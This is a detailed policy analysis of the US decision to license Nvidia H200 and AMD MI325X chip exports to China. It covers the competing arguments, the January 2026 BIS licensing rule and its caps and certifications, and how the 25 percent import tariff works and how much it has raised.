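In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia needed access to the Chinese market to fund research and development in the United States. Chip design has large fixed costs, so each additional sale helps to pay for the next generation of chips. By Huang's count, Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent in 2022 to almost nothing. The revenue from those sales could now go to Huawei's engineers instead. Trump made a broader argument in his post, promising benefits for jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

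Estimates of the money at stake varied widely. Huang valued China's data-center market at $50 billion for 2025, while Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimated that the H200 could bring in $10 billion a year if China accepted it. Nvidia had removed China's data centers from its forecasts. The company's revenue was $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025. At that rate, Huang's figure would equal about 22 percent of annual sales and Bloomberg's about 4 percent.

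Nvidia had reached that $57 billion with almost no H20 sales, so it could fund its research without China. Limited manufacturing capacity is a stronger objection. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia probably earns more from a silicon wafer of Blackwell chips than from one of Hopper chips such as the H200. If the factories are full and American customers will buy every Blackwell, making H200s for China would reduce Nvidia's income. Sales from existing stock or spare factory capacity don't have this problem.

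The argument that chip sales fund research also applies to the buyers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that more chips lead to better AI products, which bring in revenue that companies can put back into research. An H200 sold to Alibaba would therefore help fund research at both Nvidia and Alibaba. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the Banking Committee, objected that Huang had too much money at stake to be an objective adviser.

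### The US lead in computing power

The most detailed case against the sales came from analysts who tried to calculate how much of its lead the United States would lose. They considered computing power the country's one major advantage. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a Senate subcommittee that without the export controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China.

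Chinese executives had said much the same about their own position. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In May 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. These statements are worth taking seriously because the speakers had little reason to flatter US policy, although executives who want more chips have a reason to complain about shortages.

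The Institute for Progress published its estimate on 7 December, the day before the announcement. It compared how much of the AI computing power made in 2026 the United States and China would each obtain, using the B300's 8-bit speed as the unit. China's total included Huawei's output, which the institute expected to be tiny, and any H200s that Chinese companies could afford. The institute assumed that these companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwell chips, plus up to $15 billion in government subsidies, and get 70 percent as much computing power per dollar. In some scenarios it also reduced the American total, assuming that Nvidia would shift production from Blackwells to H200s.

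With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 times as much new computing power as China. With unlimited exports, the ratio would drop to between 4.0 and 1.3, depending on Chinese demand. If American companies made full use of Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic, the ratio would be 49 without exports and between 6.7 and 2.1 with unlimited exports.

Exports cause only part of the drop in these ratios, because the export scenarios also include some smuggled Blackwells and the 21-to-49 baseline includes none. The ratios also count only one year's new chips. The United States had far more chips already installed, so even a ratio of 1.3 would have left it well ahead in total.

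The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. It based these figures on China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, which was 20 to 25 percent, and on the fact that three million H200s would be only about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia made in 2026. The council concluded that the 2026 sales would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the three million chips equally and each put its 750,000 in one data center, each center would be almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which the council ranked as the largest then operating.

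Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the State Department until mid-2025 and then joined the council, said that three million H200s would "at least triple" the computing power China could add in 2026. His claim is consistent with the council's aggressive scenario, in which Huawei's two million chips for 2026 equal about 1.3 million H200s in TPP. Adding three million H200s would multiply that total by 3.4. In the middle scenario, they would multiply it by 5.7.

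Supporters replied that China would still be getting old chips. ITIF pointed out that the Hopper design dated from 2022 and that Rubin was due in 2026. Administration aides said the policy preserved a lead of roughly 18 months for American buyers, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei*. But developers can compensate for using older chips by linking more of them together. By the Institute for Progress's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. In *Don’t Feed the Beast*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Smith (2025) also objected that the H200 was far more powerful than anything China could make.

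A better reply is that the government could limit the number of chips sold. The Carnegie Endowment thought the effect depended on whether the United States sold a few hundred thousand or several million. In January 2026, a rule capped exports in proportion to American sales. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, published afterwards by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that about 890,000 chips could go to China and judged that even this many would seriously strengthen the country's leading AI companies. By November, US officials had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD, close to the IAPS estimate.

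If every approved chip had the H200's performance and reached a Chinese data center, the approvals would multiply China's new computing power for 2026 by about 2.4 in the council's middle scenario and 1.7 in the aggressive one. A limit of this kind therefore greatly reduces the effect but still leaves it large. Any actual increase depends on deliveries, which the approvals did not guarantee.

### Use by China's military

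Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce Department official under President Obama, said it was "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade", and that administrations of both parties had refused to assist China's military modernization. Michael Horowitz, a defense and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that commercial competition in AI will last for decades, but that many US military leaders believe Xi wants the ability to invade Taiwan by 2027. He added that research shows China's military has been actively looking for Nvidia chips. Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, expected China to use the H200 for surveillance as well.

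Nvidia answered that the chips would go only to commercial customers vetted by the Commerce Department. Vetting can keep a military institute from ordering chips in its own name, but it is much less effective once a cloud company owns them, because the company can rent computing time to customers the exporter never sees. McGuire, in *New AI Chip Export Policy*, called the January rule that set the conditions "strategically incoherent and unenforceable".

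The list of approved buyers shows how hard it is to separate commercial from military customers. Officials authorized 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, and also approved Baidu and the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon listed some recipients only after officials had approved them. A listing reflects alleged military links and does not show that a company would use these chips for military work.

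A ban also has limits. On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department said it had broken up a smuggling ring that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. An army that needs a few thousand chips for a specific program may be able to get them illegally. Controls work better against projects that require hundreds of thousands of chips, and those are mostly commercial. The military argument is therefore strongest where it overlaps with the argument about total computing power, because better Chinese AI models in general would give the armed forces better models to adapt.

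### Supply for American buyers

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Banking Committee, wanted Huang to explain publicly why Nvidia would favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed the same chips. The H200 and Blackwell chips compete for the same production capacity because they use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, similar packaging and closely related TSMC manufacturing processes.

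If memory is the scarce part, H200s made for China use memory that could have gone into Blackwell chips for American customers. An H200 performs about 7.0 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each gigabyte of memory, compared with about 11.7 trillion for a B200. The same memory would therefore have supported about 1.7 times as much computing power in B200s.

The concern that exports would divert supply from American customers applies only to chips that Nvidia has yet to make. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, which opposed large sales, wrote that exports could use up inventory that those customers would otherwise buy, or take up manufacturing capacity that would otherwise make comparable or better chips for them. It found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s at current prices would use up inventory that Americans wanted. Global sales of Hopper chips had been low since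 early 2025, even though the H200s already installed were fully in use. The institute added that buyers might want more at a lower price.

Making new H200s for China is harder to defend than selling existing stock. IAPS reports that Nvidia said it was going ahead with production for Chinese customers, which would use scarce capacity while memory and packaging were in short supply. The January licensing rule required exporters to address the effect on supply, but the Institute for Progress complained that it gave no method for measuring diversion. Warren's objection was therefore weak for the first chips Nvidia sold from stock, but it would have become stronger with every additional order.

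### Forecasts of Chinese demand

Several of these arguments depended on how many chips China would buy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Progress expected more than two million in a year without restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations used a figure of three million for 2026. McGuire thought that China "would almost certainly accept" the H200 because it was better than any Chinese chip. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group also expected Chinese regulators to soften. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on China, was more cautious. He said that Chinese companies wanted H200s, but "Beijing still has to let them in".

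The analysts were roughly right about what companies wanted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November 2026 that exporters had sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, though applications are not orders and may exceed what exporters expect to ship. The analysts overestimated how much of that demand would turn into sales. US officials approved about a quarter of the chips, and Nvidia's reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 was followed by a halt.

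That outcome weakens arguments on both sides. Sales this small could not tie China's developers to CUDA or pay for much of Nvidia's research. They also could not have narrowed the US lead by as much as predicted in the models that assumed two or three million chips. Warren's fear of a large diversion of supply depended on similarly high sales. The comparison with Huawei's systems did not depend on Chinese demand, and the military argument depended on it only partly, because a small number of chips can matter to a military user.

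Bloomberg Intelligence's revenue estimate was the closest, at least for a time. It estimated $10 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a quarter, which is almost exactly what Nvidia booked in the quarter to October. Colette Kress, who had just replaced Huang as interim chief executive, gave investors no reason for the halt, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan.

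## The January 2026 licensing rule

Trump's post left the details to the Commerce Department, which settled them in five weeks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on 13 January 2026. The rule took effect on 15 January, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. BIS did not invite public comment first because the export-control statute exempts such rules from that requirement.

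Exporters still need a license to send any H200 to China, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two performance limits, provided the exporter makes the required certifications. Officials can approve an application before seeing the certifications if the exporter commits to submitting them before export.

### The two performance limits

A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

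| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X row uses AMD's published specifications, including a dense 16-bit speed of about 1,307 trillion operations per second. The chip's TPP is less than 1 percent below the 21,000 limit, while the H200's is about 25 percent below. BIS names both chips as examples of what qualifies, and it probably chose the limit so that AMD's chip would qualify.

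A chip has to meet both limits. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* joins them with "or", which would make the rule much looser. For example, the B30A, the Blackwell chip that Nvidia was developing for China, would have had half the B300's TPP of 54,000. That is 27,000, which is over the first limit. If Nvidia had also halved the memory bandwidth, to about 4,000 gigabytes per second, the chip would have met the second limit easily and qualified under McGuire's wording, even though it fails the actual rule.

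The memory bandwidth limit closes the gap that Nvidia used for the H20. BIS did not limit interconnect bandwidth, which applicants only have to report. A chip just below the rule's two limits could therefore qualify even with very fast links, which make large training clusters more efficient.

### Protecting American supply

The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The applicant reports how many units it has shipped to American customers for use in the country, lists the chip's specifications and explains any changes since launch. The availability requirement discourages exporters from designing another chip for China that fits just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. Officials can easily confirm that a chip as common as the H200 was on sale. However, the date appears only in the rule's summary, not in the certifications, so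 a chip launched later might qualify under the detailed text. A chip sold only in China would still fail the volume cap, which is half the volume shipped to American customers.

The exporter must also certify that there is enough supply in the United States. It may not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any American order, existing or new, beyond normal lead times. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, points out that this requirement covers all of the applicant's "advanced-node" chips, including gaming cards and server processors. But the rule protects only orders for use in the United States, so an American company equipping a data center abroad to serve foreign users is not covered.

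An American customer whose order was late could complain to BIS, but it would have to link the delay to a Chinese sale. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* concludes that BIS has no other reliable way to check the exporter's claim. The Institute for Progress is more hopeful, and suggests that BIS ask applicants for their stock, their order backlog, delivery times over the previous two years and the prices they offer in each country.

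Under the institute's test, an export diverts supply if even one American customer would buy at the Chinese price but can't. Chinese orders were reportedly priced at about $27,000 per chip, while American online prices were around $30,000 to $34,000. But large American buyers negotiate discounts and may already have been able to pay less than $27,000. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so Nvidia could probably make this certification truthfully for chips it already had in stock.

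For new production, the exporter must also certify that making chips for China will not divert foundry capacity (time on contract manufacturers' production lines) from similar or more advanced chips for American users. This protects Nvidia's competitors and their customers, as well as Nvidia's own customers. Nvidia can't know what TSMC would otherwise have made on those lines, and IAPS notes that foundries have no incentive to tell BIS. The Institute for Progress recommends that officials question TSMC and the memory manufacturers directly and consider counting missing information against the applicant.

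Public evidence made the foundry claim difficult to support in early 2026. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, which makes about 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold all its output for 2026.

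Nvidia reportedly made about 250,000 H200s between early January and early March, then moved production capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips while it waited for Chinese import approval. The switch is good evidence that the two products compete for the same factories. The Institute for Progress calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, because an H200 uses six stacks of memory and a B200 uses eight of the same type. This is a maximum because it assumes memory production cannot grow. Strict enforcement would probably have limited Nvidia to the chips it already had, reportedly about 700,000 in late 2025.

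### The 50 percent volume cap

For each chip model, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American total covers shipments from the first commercial delivery to the date of the license application. BIS wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States.

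Nvidia doesn't publish the number of H200s it sells in the United States. The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on about 2.1 million H200s sold worldwide by the end of 2025, with 75 percent of them used in the United States. In the rule's own measure, the cap works out as follows:

American shipments: 2,100,000 × 0.75 = 1,575,000 chips

Their total TPP: 1,575,000 × 15,824 = about 24.9 billion

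Half of that: about 12.5 billion

H200s allowed: 12.5 billion ÷ 15,824 = about 787,500

Identical chips have the same TPP, so the cap for them is half the number shipped to American users. BIS identifies each product by its specifications, so Nvidia couldn't use the H200's sales history to export a larger number of slower chips.

| Estimate | H200s sold | Share used in the US | H200s allowed in China | Total with AMD's MI325X |
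|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | about 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 | about 817,000 chips |
| CNAS | 2 million | 85% | 850,000 | about 890,000 H200 equivalents |
| McGuire | about 2 million | all | about 1 million | no estimate |

The estimates differ mainly in the share of H200s they assume Nvidia sold for use in the United States. CNAS based its 85 percent on the location of the world's AI supercomputers outside China, while McGuire treated all two million as American sales. CNAS and the Institute for Progress both started from Epoch AI's sales figures, so their similar results do not independently confirm each other. The institute put the highest likely total at about one million chips to allow for sales that Epoch missed. The approvals up to November 2026 are within that limit.

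The total could be much larger if officials also approved H100s and older AMD chips, which are below both performance limits. CNAS estimates that exporters could then send China the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. It considers this unlikely because, among the qualifying chips, only the H200 and MI325X were subject to the new 25 percent tariff.

IAPS, which took its starting estimate from CNAS, expected the cap to rise at first by 150,000 chips a quarter as Americans bought more. That would require American customers to buy 300,000 qualifying chips a quarter. H100 and H200 sales had fallen to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so the cap is more likely to hardly change, as both CNAS and the Institute for Progress expected.

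BIS can check the cap more easily than most of the other conditions, because sellers have records of their shipments. It may still be unsure where some chips ended up, since a cloud company can buy them in the United States and install them elsewhere. Applications that exceed the cap return to a presumption of denial, but officials can still approve them, and the administration can rewrite the rule.

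Even if exporters stayed within the cap, China would gain a lot of computing power. CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half of the 890,000 that it thought the rule would allow. That many H200s would provide close to all the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Because the cap depends on past American sales and not on Chinese production, it doesn't keep exports small relative to what China can make itself.

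McGuire was more worried about the government applying the same formula to newer chips. If China were allowed half as many of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips as American customers had bought, exports could reach 2.5 million in 2027. McGuire estimated that this would increase the computing power China installed that year by more than 1,000 percent, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone.

### Controlling who uses the chips

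The remaining certifications about the buyer are meant to keep the chips away from China's armed forces, intelligence services and weapons programs. The exporter must obtain and send BIS a description of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, the checks a company uses to establish who its customers are. It must also describe the physical security at the data center. Officials can reject a weak plan, but after approving one, they depend largely on the Chinese company to follow it once the chips arrive.

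CNAS doubts that a company such as Alibaba would defy the Communist Party by turning away or reporting a customer, especially since Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. The United States could refuse further licenses to a buyer that broke its promises. IAPS argues that this threat is weak if the buyer has already received hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction, and notes that the H200 has no remote off switch.

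The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or whose parent company is based in one of those places. Remote users are cloud customers who rent computing time without handling a chip. Since 2009 BIS had taken the view that export rules did not cover selling cloud computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley. By making disclosure a condition of favorable review, BIS could ask about rentals that it did not otherwise control.

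A list of intended customers goes out of date when new ones sign up, and a listed company can run work for someone else. The exporter also gets its information from the Chinese buyer, which has an interest in the sale. BIS could compare the names with its lists of restricted companies, but to see who was using the chips it would need the buyer's records, which the rule gives it no explicit right to inspect.

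The conditions for cloud companies also cover the AI models that customers train on the chips. A cloud company and its customers must not transfer a model's weights to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees. They also must not give banned users remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, the ban on transfers would prevent a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s, as Alibaba does with many of its models. Officials would easily notice a public release but would have little chance of detecting a private transfer between two companies in China. IAPS describes BIS as having few staff and outdated technology for such work.

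The exporter must certify separately that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It must also confirm that no military user, and no company on BIS's restricted-party lists, will get remote access. A front company could get around these checks. CNAS gives the example of Sophgo, through which Huawei probably obtained the TSMC dies for its Ascend chips.

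Ordinary commercial suppliers are also a problem. CSET research cited by CNAS found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations that had won more than one AI-related contract from China's military were civilian companies that reported no state ownership. McGuire finds a promise from Tencent to exclude the military hard to believe, given the company's Pentagon listing. That listing does not automatically disqualify the company, because the certification uses BIS's own definition of a military user.

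CNAS recommends requiring chips to report their location, which could reveal that someone had moved them to a military site. It says Nvidia has reportedly developed a way to do this. But location data would not identify a military customer who rented chips through a commercial data center.

### Testing and the route through the United States

Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory can test a sample it selects from the batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States, no controlling owner from China or another country under a US arms embargo, and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

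Testing is meant to stop an exporter from sending faster chips than its license allows. It is probably the easiest condition to enforce, because BIS receives the results before the chips leave the country. Sampling could miss a few faster chips mixed into a batch, but Nvidia would risk a great deal by mislabeling its products. Performance tests do not show who will use the chips.

To export H200s to China under the new policy, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, have them tested and then export them. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the shortest route to a Chinese customer would avoid the United States, but the policy covers only exports from the United States. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), by the law firm Covington, confirms that shipments from other countries keep the presumption of denial.

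BIS doesn't explain in the rule why it excluded direct shipments. Requiring tests in the United States gives the government a chance to inspect the chips, but a laboratory in Taiwan could measure their speed just as well. CNAS and IAPS both suggest that the government requires the chips to pass through the United States so that it can collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

The presumption of denial also remains for transfers within China, so a company that buys H200s under a license cannot freely resell them to another Chinese company. It applies to data centers that Chinese companies own in other countries, too. In guidance on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licenses to supply Chinese companies outside China. So Tencent had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Singapore. McGuire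 sees an advantage in this, because Chinese companies can't use the chips to compete with American cloud companies abroad, but also a drawback, because every licensed chip adds to computing power inside China.

### BIS's reasons and the problem of enforcement

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it acted to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in a press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is close to Huang's argument that Chinese developers should keep using American products. BIS offered no estimate of how much American companies would gain or how much computing power China would acquire.

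BIS also stated that the rule's main direct benefit was improved national security, but most of its conditions are meant to limit the harm that the exports might do. McGuire calls this incoherent. He argues that if officials apply the conditions faithfully, they will probably block most or all exports, because few sellers could prove that new production has no effect on American supply. If officials apply them loosely, the conditions will not prevent the harm that led to the controls.

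The most common criticism of the rule is that it relies on the exporter's word. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but it doesn't commit to a particular check. McGuire argues that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that an exporter knowingly made a false statement. That argument is persuasive for certifications about effects on American supply and end use in China, but much less so for those about shipment totals and chip performance, which officials can compare with company records and laboratory results. Exporters also had reason to be careful, and ArentFox Schiff warned them about the risk of certifying.

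The rule's strictness depends on the officials who review the applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026, citing three anonymous people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals. This doesn't prove that staff skipped checks, but several certifications require judgments about factories, prices and foreign customers, and officials in a hurry are more likely to accept what the exporter tells them.

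Little was known early on about how Chinese buyers would behave. In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

### Status in December 2026

The January rule appears to have still been in force in early December 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a major change to its chip controls on 19 November, but neither the summary in its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes mentions a repeal of the H200 policy. A repeal therefore doesn't seem to have caused Nvidia's decision to stop shipping, which the company disclosed two days before the November rule took effect.

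The November rule deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center now needs a license if they know the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 758 H200s, to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case and exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks. Before this change, a Chinese company that could not get a license to buy H200s could legally rent them in a third country.

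## The 25 percent government share

BIS left the 25 percent government share Trump announced out of its January licensing rule. The government collects the money through an import tariff instead, probably because US law makes it very hard to charge a company for permission to export.

### Two bans on charging for exports

The Constitution's Export Clause reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It binds Congress as well as the president, so a new law could not authorize an export tax. Congress could repeal the other ban, which is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute under which BIS issues licenses. ECRA provides that no "fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application.

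The Supreme Court reads the Export Clause broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the Court has rejected taxes on bills of lading, which are cargo shipping papers, and on marine insurance for exports. Exporters still owe general taxes such as corporate income tax. The government may also charge user fees for services it provides, but courts are less likely to accept a charge as a user fee if it rises with the value of the goods.

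A share of export revenue fits neither exception well. It applies only to export sales, and it rises with the price of the chips, regardless of how much BIS spends reviewing the application. When Trump announced the earlier 15 percent arrangement for the H20, Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he didn't see how anyone could call it a user fee. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered that arrangement likely unconstitutional.

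The government's best answer in the H20 case was that those chips could go straight from Taiwan to China, while the Export Clause covers only goods exported "from any State". Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, notes that some court decisions suggest the clause applies only to goods leaving American soil, though the Supreme Court has not settled the point.

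Shipping the chips from Taiwan doesn't take them outside ECRA, because BIS also licenses those shipments. The dispute over ECRA's fee ban is about how much "in connection with" covers. Several former officials questioned the legality of the H20 arrangement in interviews with Export Compliance Daily (2025), while a BIS official pointed out that the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the fee ban, so its scope is uncertain.

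### The tariff of 14 January 2026

The day after BIS released its rule, Trump signed Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which puts a 25 percent duty on certain AI chips that enter the United States. He acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The duty took effect on 15 January, the same day as the licensing rule, and has no end date.

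The official reason for the tariff is dependence on foreign factories. The Commerce Department found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, and that imports of AI chips threaten national security when they do not help build the American technology supply chain. The department sent Trump these findings on 22 December 2025, two weeks after he announced the 25 percent share.

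The duty applies to chips in either of two narrow performance ranges. In the first, TPP is between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth is between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. In the second, TPP is between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth is between 5,800 and 6,200.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | In a tariff range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
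| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The ranges closely fit the two chips that BIS named in its licensing rule. They leave out Blackwell chips, which American companies were buying in far larger numbers by then, so the duty does almost nothing to reduce dependence on foreign factories. In the proclamation, Trump presents the duty as a first phase and says that broader chip tariffs may follow trade negotiations.

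Most H200s that stay in the United States are exempt. The exemptions cover chips for American data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add other uses. Some definitions are generous. A startup, for example, can have annual revenue of more than $1 billion.

The data-center exemption covers only facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so a bank that imported H200s for a 20-megawatt data center would not qualify. The bank might still claim the exemption for research and development, which the proclamation defines broadly enough to include applying existing knowledge to produce a useful service. The Congressional Research Service considered it unclear whether the duty would apply to any chip for domestic use.

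Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) warns that a company owes the tariff on covered chips it brings into the United States before selling them to customers in any other country, not only China. A company selling to a German customer can avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, but one selling to a Chinese customer can't if it wants case-by-case review, because BIS requires the chips to be tested in the United States.

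### One H200 from Taiwan to China

Suppose Nvidia has a license to sell an H200 to a Chinese cloud company and declares a customs value of $27,000, the reported price in Chinese orders.

1. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan. The US government charges nothing at this stage.
2. The finished chip arrives in the United States, and the importer declares it to US Customs and Border Protection. A chip bound for China fits none of the exemptions, so the importer owes 25 percent of $27,000, or $6,750.
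3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment. Nvidia pays the laboratory for its work but owes the government nothing more.
4. Nvidia exports the chip under its license. BIS charges no fee, and customs officials do not return the $6,750.
5. Chinese customs officials decide whether to admit the chip. If they refuse, Nvidia has paid the duty without completing the sale.

The last step gives Nvidia a good reason to keep China-bound chips in Taiwan until it is confident that Beijing will let them in.

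An importer that re-exports goods can normally reclaim up to 99 percent of the duty, a refund known as drawback. With drawback, Nvidia would get back about $6,680 of its $6,750 and the government would keep almost nothing, so the proclamation rules it out for this tariff.

It also covers foreign-trade zones, which are sites inside the country that customs law treats as outside it for most duties. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), covered chips must enter a zone in "privileged foreign status". This status fixes a chip's tariff treatment on arrival, so a company cannot avoid the duty by building the chip into another product before releasing it onto the American market.

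The zone rule may leave a gap. The duty applies to goods "entered for consumption", and goods exported directly from a zone ordinarily are not. On a literal reading, Nvidia could perhaps have its chips tested inside a zone and ship them to China without paying the duty. Officials could close this gap through the license conditions. Nvidia has told investors that any H200 it ships under the program will be subject to the tariff.

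### Who pays the $6,750

The importer pays the duty to customs but can try to recover it from the buyer. If Nvidia leaves its price at $27,000, it keeps $20,250 after the duty. If it adds the whole duty to the price, the Chinese company pays $33,750, near the top of the $30,000 to $34,000 range of American online prices. Nvidia and the buyer could also split the duty.

Dong quotes Nvidia's warning that it might not be able to "pass along all or any" of the earlier 15 percent charge on H20s, and assumes the same is true of the H200. That assumption seems too pessimistic. The H200 is much better than anything Chinese buyers could get from Huawei in early 2026, so they had more reason to accept a higher price. But Beijing was discouraging purchases, and a price increase would have strengthened its case against them.

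The government's 25 percent share works against one of the administration's arguments for the sales whether Nvidia raises its price or accepts a lower profit. A higher price makes Huawei's chips more competitive, while a lower profit leaves Nvidia with less money for American research.

The tariff also does not necessarily give the government 25 percent of the revenue, as Trump promised. If Nvidia adds the full duty to a $27,000 price, the $6,750 duty is only 20 percent of the $33,750 the buyer pays. The customs value could reduce the share even more. US law normally bases it on the price in the sale that brings the goods into the United States. If Nvidia imports chips that it has bought from a manufacturer or a foreign subsidiary, that price may be well below what the Chinese customer pays.

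| Declared customs value | Duty | Duty as a share of a $27,000 sale |
|---|---|---|
| $27,000 | $6,750 | 25% |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | 18.5% |
| $10,000 | $2,500 | 9.3% |

The two lower values are only illustrations, since Nvidia does not appear to have disclosed what it declares.

### How much the government has received

Neither the Treasury nor Customs and Border Protection appears to have published a separate revenue figure for this tariff, so Nvidia's sales are the best guide. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. A 25 percent duty on the full amount would be $600 million.

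The true figure could be lower for several reasons. Nvidia may have declared customs values below its selling prices. It may also have added the duty to those prices, in which case the $2.4 billion could consist of $1.92 billion for the products and $480 million for the duty. The "Hopper products" in the total could also include H20s or H100s, which would owe nothing under this tariff because they are outside its performance ranges.

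The $600 million is a ceiling on the duty for products sold in that quarter, which may differ from what customs collected during the quarter, because Nvidia could have imported some of the chips earlier or imported others that it had not yet sold. The estimate also assumes that Nvidia's own products crossed the border. If another company imported complete servers containing H200s, it would owe duty on the value of the whole server, including parts that Nvidia did not sell. The estimate excludes any payments by AMD.

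Receipts before that quarter were probably small, because few H200s had reached China by July, as Quaggin reported. Later receipts will likely be small too, because the company left Chinese data-center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter, as Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

If all of the roughly 880,000 chips approved by November had entered the United States at $27,000 each, the duty would have been about $5.9 billion. Sales in Nvidia's October quarter account for at most about a tenth of that duty.

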